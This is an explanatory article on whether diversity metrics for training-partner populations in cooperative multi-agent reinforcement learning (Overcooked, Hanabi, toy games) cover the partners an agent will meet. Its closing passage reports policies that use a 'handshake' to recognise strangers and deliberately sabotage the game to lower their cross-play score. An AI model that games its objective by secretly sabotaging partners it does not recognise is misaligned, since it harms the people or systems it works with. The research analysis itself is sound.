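# Whether partner diversity metrics track the partners that matter

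## What does it mean for training partners to cover the partners an agent will meet?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Some of these programs will have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, as when a care robot works beside whoever lives in the house or a self-driving car shares a junction with cars from other firms. Developers can seldom train an agent with the partners it will eventually meet, so they usually have it practise with a training population, which is a set of computer-generated partners. They often judge a population by a diversity metric, a score that rises as its members differ more from one another. They expect a varied enough population to provide coverage, meaning that it prepares the agent for most of the partners it will meet.

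The substitute can fail badly in Overcooked, a kitchen game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players move around a small grid, fill pots with ingredients and carry the finished soup to a serving counter. Both receive the same reward for each soup, and the layouts make them share pots, corridors and counters.

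Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup needs three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points, a mixture earns nothing, and fetching tomatoes takes more walking. They trained an agent with Fictitious Co-Play, a method from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Its training partners had learned by maximising the game's score, and all of them cooked only onions. With people who also preferred onions, the agent averaged 343.65 points a game, or about 17 soups. With a script that keeps putting tomatoes into pots, it averaged 15.6 points, less than one soup. It ignored its partner's tomatoes and added onions to the same pots, which ruined the soups.

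Yu and colleagues' agent had trained with some partners whose rewards were altered to favour handling tomatoes. It averaged 277.9 with the same script and lost almost nothing with the onion cooks (340.3). The script is an extreme partner because it never serves soup. With another script that spends half its time placing tomatoes and half delivering soup, the gap between the agents shrank to 177.9 against 234.6.

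### Policies, returns and best responses

Overcooked is a two-player game with a shared reward. At each step t the game is in some state s_t, both players choose an action, and both receive the reward R that the state and the two actions determine. The game then moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the player has observed so far. When an agent with policy π plays with a partner p, the expected return is

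J(π, p) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t, b_t) ],

where a_t and b_t are the actions of the agent and the partner, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A best response to p is a policy that earns the highest expected return with p:

BR(p) = argmax_π J(π, p).

With a partner who fills pots with tomatoes, a best response helps to finish the tomato soup and serves it.

A wrong guess about the other player does more harm when the players share a reward. Carroll and colleagues compare two small game trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst case, expects 3 points, and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, but its partner doesn't make the move needed to reach it, and both end up with 1. An agent that has only practised against strong players can therefore do well enough in chess or poker, where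 an opponent's mistakes help it, and still be a poor teammate.

### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

This can happen even when the partner makes no mistakes. Many cooperative games have several good solutions, called conventions, each of which works only if both players choose it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Two policies that learn together soon settle on a lever and win every time, but policies that learned separately have no reason to have settled on the same one. Strangers who choose at random match one time in ten.

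Self-play pairs policies that were trained together, and cross-play pairs policies that were trained separately. Self-play can also mean training a program by having it play with itself. The difference between an agent's scores in the two settings shows how much it depends on conventions shared only with its training partners.

Hu and colleagues tested how well agents play with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and score up to 25 points by building coloured stacks in order. Players learn about their own hands from a limited supply of hints and from what their partner's moves imply. Twelve agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading method at the time, averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves (self-play) and 2.52 when paired with each other (cross-play). One agent used a hint about a particular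 colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Good cross-play does not prove that an agent's training covered the partners it will meet, either. For a trial with 20 members of a board game club, Hu and colleagues picked a self-play agent that scored 20.99 with agents differing from it only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. People averaged 9.15 with it. The trial was small, with twenty people and one agent, but such a large drop suggests that the agents trained from other seeds were a poor sample of the partners it went on to meet.

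### Training against a population

If an agent trained with one partner learns only one convention, an obvious remedy is to train it with many partners. Fictitious Co-Play does this in two stages. In the first, Strouse and colleagues trained 32 partners by self-play, each with a different random seed so that they might arrive at different conventions. They saved each partner at three points: before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. The earlier versions stand in for less skilled players.

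In the second stage, they froze these partners and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool, which we call the training population T. Training aims to find the policy π with the highest average J(π, q) over the partners q in T. Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to adapt to them, whereas partners that kept learning could adapt to the agent instead.

Many later methods keep the second stage but change how the first one produces partners, which is where diversity metrics are used. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still trains its agent on a population of self-play partners, and it compares several methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, in Overcooked games with 73 people.

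### Two kinds of stranger

Two research traditions describe unfamiliar partners differently. The older is ad hoc teamwork, which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They asked for an agent that can work well with teammates it does not know, on tasks to which they can all contribute. The teammates may be rescue robots from another country or old programs that nobody can change any more. To compare two candidates, they propose drawing a competent team from a pool, replacing one randomly chosen member with each candidate in turn, and adding up each candidate's scores over many draws.

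Zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues introduced it, is narrower because each agent has to do well only with partners that were also built for zero-shot coordination. Several designers build agents independently and cannot coordinate on the strategies those agents will use, though they can ask which learning rule they should all adopt. The agents' policies are fixed before they meet.

Suppose that one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 and the rest still give 1. Self-play training settles on one of the levers that give 1, so two agents trained separately this way choose the same lever one time in nine. Designers who reason about the problem in the same way will all choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a unique reward. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, formalized this as a problem in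 which players share a learning algorithm but have no common labels for actions and observations. They concluded that their formal version misses the original aim, because its optimal solution still relies on arbitrary tie-breaking.

The distinction matters for coverage because it affects how much the designer knows about the partner. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, the designer knows a good deal, since both sides follow the same rule. Stone and colleagues' definition allows the partner to be a person with their own preferences, such as a dislike of onions. Later papers often blur the two. Strouse and colleagues, for example, treat the names as synonyms while training agents for human partners. People and other developers' agents belong to Stone and colleagues' broader problem, whichever name a paper uses.

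### From robustness to coverage

How well an agent copes with strangers is usually a matter of averages. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, define the robustness of a policy as its mean return over a set E of evaluation partners:

M(π) = (1/|E|) Σ_{p in E} J(π, p).

The ideal training population is then the one that produces the agent with the highest M. In theory, that population is E itself, because an agent that maximises its average return over E has, by construction, the best attainable score on E.

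The developer does not know E, and knows even less about the deployment partners that E stands in for. Recording people is slow and costly and raises privacy concerns. Other developers may not share their agents, or may not have built them yet. Stone and colleagues assumed that the candidate knows the pool of possible teammates but not which of them it is facing. A developer who generates a population from scratch does not know even the pool. Partial knowledge does help. For example, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a model to imitate the players, and then trained an agent with that model as its partner. In most kitchens the agent did better with real people than agents trained only with other programs.

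Rahman and colleagues reason that, without such data, the developer can still lower the risk that the agent meets a partner it can't respond to well by teaching it as many different best responses as possible. A diversity metric measures progress towards that goal, but it depends only on the training population and the game, not on the deployment partners.

To ask whether the score tracks the right thing, one needs a quantity in which they do appear. Let D be the set of deployment partners, and let f(p) be the frequency with which the agent meets partner p, so that the frequencies add up to 1. Let B(T) be the set of best responses that the agent can learn from the training population T, and let e be a small tolerance, such as 0.1. The coverage of T is

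C(T) = Σ_{p in D} f(p) · 1[ max_{b in B(T)} J(b, p) ≥ (1 − e) · J(BR(p), p) ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. In words, coverage is the share of encounters in which the partner is someone for whom the population teaches a near-best response.

This working definition combines published notions, and none of the papers above states it in this form. The frequencies correspond to the unknown distribution of human policies in Yu and colleagues' account. The set B(T) is the repertoire that Rahman and colleagues want to enlarge. The comparison with a best response follows Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who in *ZSC-Eval* score an agent by how close its return comes to that of an approximate best response to each partner. They object to raw mean returns because high scores are possible with only some partners. The formula assumes that returns are not negative.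 It also counts a partner as covered if no policy can earn anything with them, so it makes sense only for partners with whom some policy can do reasonably well.

In Cooperative Reaching, two players on a five-by-five grid earn a reward when they stand in the same corner. The reward is 1 in two opposite corners and 0.75 in the other two. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of deployment partners always walk to one of the higher-reward corners, 30% to the other, and 20% and 10% to the two lower-reward corners. A training population whose members visit only the two higher-reward corners has a coverage of 0.7. Adding a hundred partners who take new routes to those corners leaves coverage at 0.7, because their differences are superficial and the agent can respond to all of them in the same way, by following them to the corner. Adding one partner who walks to the corner chosen by 20% of deployment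 partners raises coverage to 0.9.

The tomato script fails the same test by a wide margin. Yu and colleagues' agent earned a return of about 278 with it, so the best possible return is at least that high. The agent that learned from onion cooks earned less than 6% of that.

### Having the response and knowing when to use it

To succeed with a stranger, an agent must have trained with partners who required the response that the stranger needs, and it must have learned to recognise when to use that response. Coverage concerns only the first condition. Stone and colleagues compare a good ad hoc teammate to someone who has both a toolbox, with each tool suited to one class of teammates, and a method for telling which class is present.

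In the original lever game, the first condition can hold even though the second cannot be met. A population with one partner for each of the ten levers teaches the agent all ten best responses, so it fully covers partners who always pull the same lever. But the agent has to choose before it has seen its partner act, so if all ten levers are equally common among the partners, it matches only one time in ten.

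Most test games give the agent some time to work out how its partner plays. In Level-Based Foraging, two players collect objects scattered over a grid. Players and objects have levels, and an object can be collected only if the combined levels of the players collecting it are at least as high as its own. Rahman and colleagues set the levels so that every object takes both players, so the agent must go to whichever object its partner has chosen. Three objects can be collected in six possible orders, and the agent has to infer its partner's order from the partner's movements. In their experiments, the agent keeps a library of training partners with a best response to each, and identifies a new partner by its resemblance to those in the library. Yu and colleagues instead gave the agent a neural network with memory so that it could infer a partner's intentions from the game so far.

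Either kind of learning can fail even when the population is good. When Yu and colleagues trained on their varied population with only 50 or 100 games running in parallel, learning became unstable and broke down in three of their five kitchens. They attribute this to the partners' variety, which makes each update to the agent noisier. Their main experiments used 300 parallel games.

A poor score with a stranger is therefore ambiguous. Pairing the stranger with each learned best response separately can show why the agent failed. If one of them does well, the agent had the right response but didn't select it. If none does, the training population lacked a partner that required a suitable response. The onion-trained agent failed for the second reason. No partner in its population had ever required tomato soup, so it would have had no useful response even if it had been better at recognizing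 a tomato cook.

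## What do measures of behavioural difference count, and what do they miss?

Measures of behavioural diversity compare what partners do and leave out what the agent should do in response. Adding a hundred partners who take new routes to the same two corners can therefore raise a population's score without adding to coverage. The main measures use the probabilities of single actions, whole trajectories (the sequence of states and actions in a game), how accurately a classifier identifies partners from their play, or counts of events such as onions put into pots.

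### Population entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If a partner p takes action a in state s with probability p(a|s), its entropy in that state is

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a|s) log p(a|s).

A partner who always takes the same action has an entropy of 0 bits, while one who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, applied this idea to a whole population. Their method, MEP for short, averages the action probabilities of the n partners and takes the entropy of the average policy:

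PE(s) = H(p̄), where p̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σ_i p_i(a|s).

The calculation needs only the partners' action probabilities in the states that come up during training. Each partner trains with a copy of itself, and its reward at each step is

R(s_t, a_t) − α log p̄(a_t|s_t).

The added term is a bonus for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes, and α sets its size. With natural logarithms, an action with an average probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.69α, and one with 0.01 gets 4.6α. The agent then trains with partners from the finished population, and is paired more often with those it scores badly with.

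Zhao and colleagues had started from a fuller measure, which they call population diversity:

PD(s) = (1/n) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i ‖ p_j).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p_i(a|s)/p_j(a|s)) over the actions that partner i takes. It is 0 for identical policies and infinite if partner i sometimes does something that partner j never does. An unbounded bonus can stop training from converging, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the population size. Population entropy has an upper limit, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to population size. Zhao and colleagues also proved that population entropy never exceeds population diversity, so raising it raises a lower bound on population diversity.

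### Variety and noise

That floor does not guarantee that partners differ from one another, because population diversity includes each partner's own randomness. Suppose each partner can go left or right. In one population, one partner always goes left and the other always goes right. In another, both partners toss a fair coin. The average policy in both populations is half left and half right, so both have an entropy of 1 bit, even though the coin-tossers have identical policies.

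The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this ambiguity by subtracting the partners' own entropy:

JSD(s) = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σ_i H(p_i).

The two opposite partners score 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the two coin-tossers score 1 − 1 = 0. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) uses this divergence as a reward bonus when training a population of agents and a population of partners to play well together. The ADAP method also separates the two cases. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes it as minimising the average of exp(−KL) over pairs of policies. This average is 0 for the opposite partners and 1 for the coin-tossers, and it can't become infinite.

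Rearranging the formula shows that population entropy is the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus the partners' average entropy. MEP therefore rewards partners at the same rate for becoming different from one another and for becoming more random.

MEP's entropy bonus does partly reward randomness. Zhao and colleagues trained populations with values of α from 0 to 0.05 and recorded their entropy in five Overcooked kitchens. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, entropy rose from 0.988 to 1.791. A player in Overcooked has six actions, so the highest possible value is ln 6, or about 1.792 if the figures use natural logarithms, as they appear to. The average policy had therefore come very close to choosing actions at random. The divergence between n partners can't exceed ln n, which is 1.609 for the five partners that MEP uses by default, so at least 0.18 of the 1.791 must have come from randomness within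 the partners. The true share may be much larger. This fits the games Zhao and colleagues describe, in which they observed more "stochasticity" along with more variety, including a cook who throws an onion into a random spot.

Training with a partner who acts at random can be useful. Zhao and colleagues wanted an agent that would be less "panicked" by odd human actions, and a random partner does require a different response, because the agent has to do nearly all the cooking. But once the agent has learned to cook alone, a second random partner adds little.

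### Differences between whole games

A partner's choice often depends on what it saw several moves ago, so comparing policies one state at a time can miss part of its behaviour. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare trajectories instead. Their measure, TrajeDi, starts from the probability that partner i would have taken the actions in a trajectory τ of T steps. For each step t they compute

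δ_{i,t}(τ) = Π_{t'} p_i(a_{t'}|s_{t'})^(κ^|t−t'|),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts actions further from step t. Writing δ̄_t for the average of δ_{i,t} over the partners, the score is

JSD_κ = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_τ P(τ|p_i) · (1/T) Σ_t log( δ_{i,t}(τ) / δ̄_t(τ) ).

At κ = 1, every action counts fully and the score equals the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners' distributions over trajectories. At κ = 0, the score compares one action at a time. To compute the score, a developer needs sample games from each partner and the probability that each of the other partners would have made the same moves.

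TrajeDi trains the n partners together with a common best response b to all of them, and it maximises

J(b, b) + Σ_i [ J(b, p_i) + J(p_i, p_i) ] + α · JSD_κ.

Lupu and colleagues tried this on a one-move game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Rows one and two both score 1 with the first column. Each of the other eight rows scores 1 with a column of its own, and at most 0.02 with any other. They trained 50 populations of two partners each. With the diversity term, the best responses from separate runs all worked perfectly together, because every run found the first column. Without it, agents from separate runs did only slightly better than chance.

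TrajeDi succeeded here by finding two partners who need the same response. Only the first column works well with two different rows, so b can do well with two different partners only if they use rows one and two. Zero-shot coordination in Hu and colleagues' sense requires this, because separately trained agents must arrive at the same solution. But training with these two partners would not prepare an agent for a stranger who had settled on row seven.

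### Classifiers and event counts

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, measure variety by how well a classifier can identify the partner. At the start of each game, their method draws a number z, called an intent, at random from 1 to N and gives it to the partner's policy. The agent isn't told the number. A classifier q attached to the agent's network estimates z from what the agent has observed, and both players receive

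R(s, a) + λ log q(z|o),

where o is the agent's observation and λ sets the weight of the second term. The partner earns more by playing differently for each intent, while the game's own reward keeps it from being different merely by playing badly. The labels cost nothing because the method drew them itself. Lucas and Allen used 16 intents with one network design and 64 with the others.

This is closely related to TrajeDi. If the intents are equally likely, log N plus the average of log q(z|o) is at most the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's observations under the different intents, and a perfect classifier reaches that limit. The classifier also gives the agent practice in telling its partners apart, a skill it will need to choose among its learned responses.

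The classifier's input affects what counts as a difference. In *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to tidy houses and lay tables in pairs. Populations that relied on random starting conditions for their variety turned out much alike, with most partners always reaching for the bowl and leaving the fruit. Szot and colleagues gave their classifier a history of states, arguing that measures based on actions suit robots badly because many different actions lead to the same state. This choice removes differences between actions that lead to the same states, such as two ways of moving an arm to the same position, but still rewards taking routes through different rooms.

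Event counts are a coarser summary. Let c(p) be a list of how often partner p does each of several things in an average game, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. A simple measure of spread is the mean distance between these lists over all pairs of partners:

S = (2 / (n(n−1))) Σ_{i<j} ‖c(p_i) − c(p_j)‖.

Another option is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between partners. For two partners with similarity k, on a scale from 0 to 1, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0 if they are duplicates. In a larger population, a single pair of duplicates makes the whole score 0. Either version needs only game logs and a list of events, and a training method can add it to the reward. ZSC-Eval, from Wang and colleagues, also counts events, but it counts those that best responses produce.

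The events that a measure counts determine which behaviour becomes more varied when the measure is rewarded. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) shows this for a language-model agent that does household tasks without a partner in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Rewarding variety in the types of action raised the average difference between the agent's attempts from 0.0495 to 0.0780 and mainly changed the mix of actions. Rewarding variety in locations spread out the places the agent visited.

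### Three partners and two rooms

A small invented game shows how the measures can rank partners in the wrong order. Two players start in the same place, move at the same time and make four moves each. They earn 1 if they end in the same room and nothing otherwise. The corridor at the top of the building leads left to room A and right to room B, and the corridor at the bottom leads right to another door of room A. Three partners always play the same moves:

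- P1 plays up, up, up, left and reaches A.
- P2 plays down, down, down, right and also reaches A.
- P3 plays up, up, up, right and reaches B.

The simplest measure of difference is action disagreement, the share of moves on which two partners differ. P1 and P2 differ on all four moves (1.0), P2 and P3 on three (0.75), and P1 and P3 only on the last (0.25). Because these partners never act at random, population entropy and the step-by-step version of TrajeDi give the same numbers, in bits, when averaged over the four moves.

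| Pair | Action disagreement | TrajeDi, κ = 1 (bits) | Classifier, average over moves (bits) | Difference in rooms reached | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | go to A |
| P2 and P3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | go to A, go to B |
| P1 and P3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | go to A, go to B |

The classifier column is for a classifier that has the full history of moves. It can separate P2 from P1 or P3 after one move, but P1 from P3 only after the last move.

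Suppose a developer can train an agent with only two partners and picks the pair that disagrees most, P1 and P2. The agent learns only to go to A, so if half of the deployment partners go to each room, coverage is 0.5. P1 and P3 are the least diverse pair, but training with them teaches the agent both responses and raises coverage to 1. The agent would still have trouble telling P1 from P3 in time, because it has to make its last move before it sees theirs, but knowing which response to use is a separate problem.

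Only the count of rooms reached gives P1 and P2 a score of 0, because whoever chose to count rooms already knew that the reward depends on the room. A count of moves in each direction is just as easy to collect, but it gives the same misleading order as the disagreement column.

### Superficial differences and small ones that matter

Rahman and colleagues call a difference between two partners superficial if the same best response deals optimally with both. If BR(p) is the set of all best responses to p, then partners p and q differ superficially when they behave differently but BR(p) and BR(q) share a member. P1 and P2 are an example. Rahman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a similar game, in which partners take different paths to landmark A and an agent trained with them cannot coordinate with a partner who heads for landmark B. They object to superficial differences partly because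 a developer can generate only a limited number of partners, and each redundant one takes the place of a partner who would have taught the agent something.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that cooks in Overcooked can walk to the onions and back by many routes. Each route produces a new trajectory, even though the division of work stays the same. A measure of statistical divergence counts these superficial differences because its formula does not include reward.

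Conversely, a small difference in behaviour can change the best response, as with P1 and P3. Differences in convention often have this effect. Two Hanabi partners could differ only on whether a colour hint means "discard" or "play", which is the clash that Hu and colleagues saw. An agent that misread the hint would throw away a card it needed. If the hint comes up once in a game, it makes up a small fraction of the moves that a measure of behaviour averages over.

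Partners that differ only superficially waste places in the population and inflate its diversity score. Overlooking small differences that matter harms coverage more, because a developer who removes near-duplicates to make room for more varied partners may remove the only partner that needed a different response.

### How far action discounting helps

Lupu and colleagues warn that their measure, TrajeDi, can reward redundant variety. A game may have many near-identical optimal policies whose trajectories differ only in trivial ways, such as one action in a long sequence. At κ = 1, these policies can already reach the maximum score, so a real change of strategy would add nothing. They address this by lowering κ, which makes the score depend more on how often partners differ, so that a single different action adds little.

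This does help when the one differing move is trivial. Suppose P4 plays the same four moves as P1, except for one sidestep in a wide corridor. P1 and P4 score a full bit at κ = 1 but 0.25 at κ = 0, which is closer to how much the difference matters to the agent. But P1 and P3 also score 0.25 at κ = 0, and their one differing move decides which room the agent should enter. P1 and P2 keep their full bit at every value of κ because they differ on every move. For partners this rigid, any κ above 0 gives the same result as κ = 1, because a single move that a partner would never make reduces δ to zero. Partners with some randomness would fall in between. Discounting therefore reduces the credit for all rare differences, including useful ones, but not for frequent superficial ones.

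The other terms in TrajeDi's objective, the return terms, also favour P1 and P2, so they don't correct the ranking. Each of the three partners earns the full reward with a copy of itself. The common best response earns the full reward with both P1 and P2 by going to A. With P1 and P3, it must choose a room before the last move reveals which partner it has, so it can earn the full reward with only one of them, or with each of them half the time. The return terms favoured rows one and two in the matrix game for the same reason.

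### Why developers still use these measures

The strongest practical argument for measuring behavioural difference is that it takes less computation. To measure differences between best responses, as the BRDiv score does, a developer has to train a response to each partner and test it with the others. Population entropy uses probabilities that the partners' networks already produce, and Any-Play adds one small classifier. Both give a reward at every step from the start of training. Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PECAN*, said they built their population with MEP because it was computationally efficient and effective. They then created further partners by mixing the population's policies with random weights. This produces new behaviour with almost no extra computation, although an equal mixture of a partner who always goes left and one who always goes right only picks a direction at random.

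TrajeDi has more practical drawbacks. Lucas and Allen note that using it in Hanabi required changing the game's rules to make the computation manageable, and Zhao and colleagues note that its training signal can have unbounded variance. It is still used, however. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a separate TrajeDi population for each of several altered reward schemes and lets the resulting best responses vote on every action.

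Agents trained on such populations can also do well. In Overcooked games with a model of human play, the MEP agent scored higher than agents trained with TrajeDi or Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, and also beat a version that maximised population diversity, which takes more computation to calculate. On the modified Hanabi, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) report that adding TrajeDi to a population raised the cross-play score from 23.66 to 24.09 out of 25. But the Hanabi partners were trained by the same method as the agent, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar partners.

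Zhao and colleagues also prove that if some partner in the population is close enough to a person's policy, the agent's performance with that partner sets a lower limit on its performance with the person. They reason that a more diverse population is more likely to contain such a partner. That is plausible, but the proof assumes a partner near the person, and entropy measures only how spread out the partners are, even if they spread into behaviour that no person would show. Any measure of closeness also has to account for the moves that matter. P3 agrees with P1 on three moves out of four, yet an agent that treats one as the other scores nothing.

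Spread can still produce the right partners by luck. Lucas and Allen illustrate this with a guessing game. Player 1 sees either a cat or a dog and can leave, send the message 0, send the message 1, or give up 5 points to lift a curtain and show Player 2 the animal. Player 2 can leave or guess the animal. A correct guess wins both players 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Players who train together agree on what 0 and 1 mean and score 10. Two strangers may have opposite codes and score −10, so their safe option is to lift the curtain and score 5.

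With four intents, Any-Play found this safe solution every time. The reward for revealing the intent outweighed the game's own reward, so Player 1 used each of its four actions to announce one intent. The messages then carried no information about the animal, and Player 2 learned to guess only when the curtain was up. With two, three, five or six intents, private codes remained and some pairs of separately trained agents failed. The classifier's reward does not take unfamiliar partners or the curtain into account, and the method worked because the number of intents happened to match the number of actions.

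Suppose that eleven partners in the game with two rooms each take a different route, ten leading to A and one to B. At κ = 1, TrajeDi gives every group of five the same score, so a developer who relies on the score does no better than choosing five at random. A random group of five includes the partner who goes to B with probability 5/11. A random group of ten includes that partner with probability 10/11, but nine or ten of its members all teach the agent to go to A.

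## Is incompatibility between partners a better sign of useful diversity?

Measures of behaviour can rank partners wrongly because they ignore the reward. A developer can take the reward into account by pairing the partners with each other. In the two-room game, P1 and P2 earn the full reward together because both go to room A, while P1 and P3 earn nothing. A developer who counts partners as different when they fail together would keep P3 and either P1 or P2, which gives full coverage.

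*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) groups several methods based on this idea under the name cross-play minimisation. These methods reward each partner for a high return in self-play and a low return in cross-play with the rest of the population.

### From incompatibility to difference

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies (LIPO)*, train a population of teams. Each team A has two policies, A1 and A2, one for each player. Its self-play return J_SP(A) comes from games between A1 and A2, and its cross-play return J_XP(A, B) comes from games in which one player belongs to A and the other to B. Team A learns to maximise

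J_SP(A) − λ · max_{B ≠ A} J_XP(A, B),

where λ sets the weight of the cross-play term. Because of the maximum, only the team that A gets on with best counts, so a single near-duplicate in the population is enough to lower A's score.

Charakorn and colleagues justify the objective by arguing that similar policies must be compatible. If B2 acts almost exactly as A2 would in every situation, replacing A2 with B2 hardly changes the game, and the return stays about the same. A large fall in the return therefore means that the two policies differ. A standard bound makes the reasoning concrete. Suppose that in every situation the action probabilities of A2 and B2 differ by at most δ, measured as the largest gap in the probability they give to any set of actions. Over T moves, the swap has at most a Tδ chance of changing anything, so

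|J(A1, A2) − J(A1, B2)| ≤ T · δ · (R_max − R_min),

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest total rewards that a game can give. A large loss requires a large enough δ somewhere, but the policies need not differ often. One decisive move can be enough, as with P1 and P3.

In Cooperative Reaching, suppose the population already has a partner for each of the two corners with a reward of 1. With λ = 1, a third partner who takes a new route to one of those corners scores 1 − 1 = 0. A partner who goes to a corner with a reward of 0.75 scores 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, so training favours the new corner. If λ is below 0.25, the redundant partner scores higher, because 1 − λ is then more than 0.75.

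Charakorn and colleagues tested LIPO on two versions each of a one-move matrix game and Point Mass Rendezvous, in which two players must meet at a landmark. LIPO found more of the solutions than the methods they compared it with, including some with lower rewards than the best one. They also report that a LIPO population produced more robust agents in an Overcooked kitchen with several recipes.

### Two variations, and a missing frequency

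CoMeDi, from Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh's *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trains conventions one at a time and compares each new one with the most compatible of those it already has. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, this makes training more stable than in LIPO, which trains every team at once. ADVERSITY, from Cui, Lupu and colleagues' *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), trains a skilled new agent whose conventions clash with those of one existing agent.

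Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi on Blind Bandits, where neither player can see the other's choices. Many of the game's conventions lead to the same outcome and are compatible with one another, but one convention leads to a different outcome and is incompatible with all the others. ADAP, which rewards differences in action probabilities, typically found only conventions from the compatible group. CoMeDi's first convention also came from that group, but its second was consistently the incompatible one across ten runs.

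They also derive the cross-play term from a goal close to coverage. If each test partner plays with whichever convention in the set D suits it best, adding a convention π raises the average return by at least

f(π) · [ J(π, π) − max_{q in D} J(π, q) ],

where f(π) is the frequency with which test partners use π. The part in square brackets is LIPO's objective with λ = 1. The training objective leaves out f(π), which the developer does not know.

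The omission matters for coverage. In the invented example for Cooperative Reaching, 20% of deployment partners go to one of the lower-reward corners and 10% go to the other. Adding a partner for the more popular corner raises the average return by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and adding one for the less popular corner raises it by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Adding a partner for a convention that nobody uses would not raise it at all. Cross-play minimisation gives all three partners the same credit if they earn the same reward and are equally incompatible with the existing partners.

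### What pairing partners with each other can miss

Incompatible partners do not always need different responses. Suppose one cook collects onions from the left counter and another from the right, and each has a training teammate who leaves onions on the correct side. If the teammates swap teams, neither team makes any soup, so LIPO treats the two teams as completely different. But an agent that leaves the onions on a middle counter, within reach of both cooks, could serve either equally well, so the difference between the cooks is superficial. Cross-play does not reveal this because neither training teammate uses the middle counter.

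Partners can also be compatible with each other and still need different responses. Suppose two quick cooks make 12 soups a game, a quick and a slow cook make 8, and two slow cooks make 6. An agent that takes over most of the slow cook's work could make 10 soups with that cook. An agent that plays like a quick cook would make only 8, fewer than the 9 needed for a near-best response with a tolerance of 0.1. A population of quick cooks therefore does not cover the slow one. With λ = 1, LIPO would give the slow cook a score of 6 − 8 = −2 and another quick cook 12 − 12 = 0, so it would add the duplicate instead.

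Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, explain that cross-play minimisation can miss a convention that earns a high return with the best response to another partner in the population. They show that in some games this method will never produce the partners that would make the agent most robust.

Preferred roles cause a similar problem. Someone who always wants to cook and someone who always wants to fetch ingredients would work well together, but an agent has to fetch for the first and cook for the second. Two copies of a policy that always cooks would also get in each other's way, so if every policy must be able to play with a copy of itself, its low self-play return will keep it out of the population.

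Charakorn and colleagues recognise that different behaviours can be fully compatible, so they add an optional reward, similar to Any-Play's, that encourages each policy to behave in several distinguishable ways. In Point Mass Rendezvous, a LIPO population of four found every landmark with or without this reward, and the reward mainly made the routes more varied. Cui and colleagues deliberately generate expert partners and note that earlier saved versions can supply weaker ones. Using those versions would help with the slow cook if slowness resembles unfinished training, but it would not produce a skilled partner who insists on the stove.

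### Deliberate failure with strangers

A policy can also lower its cross-play return by recognising an unfamiliar partner and sabotaging the game. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that starts by putting a plate in an odd place, a signal they call a handshake. Its training teammate picks up the plate, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook sabotages the game. Two teams with different handshakes can be incompatible even if they cook in almost the same way.

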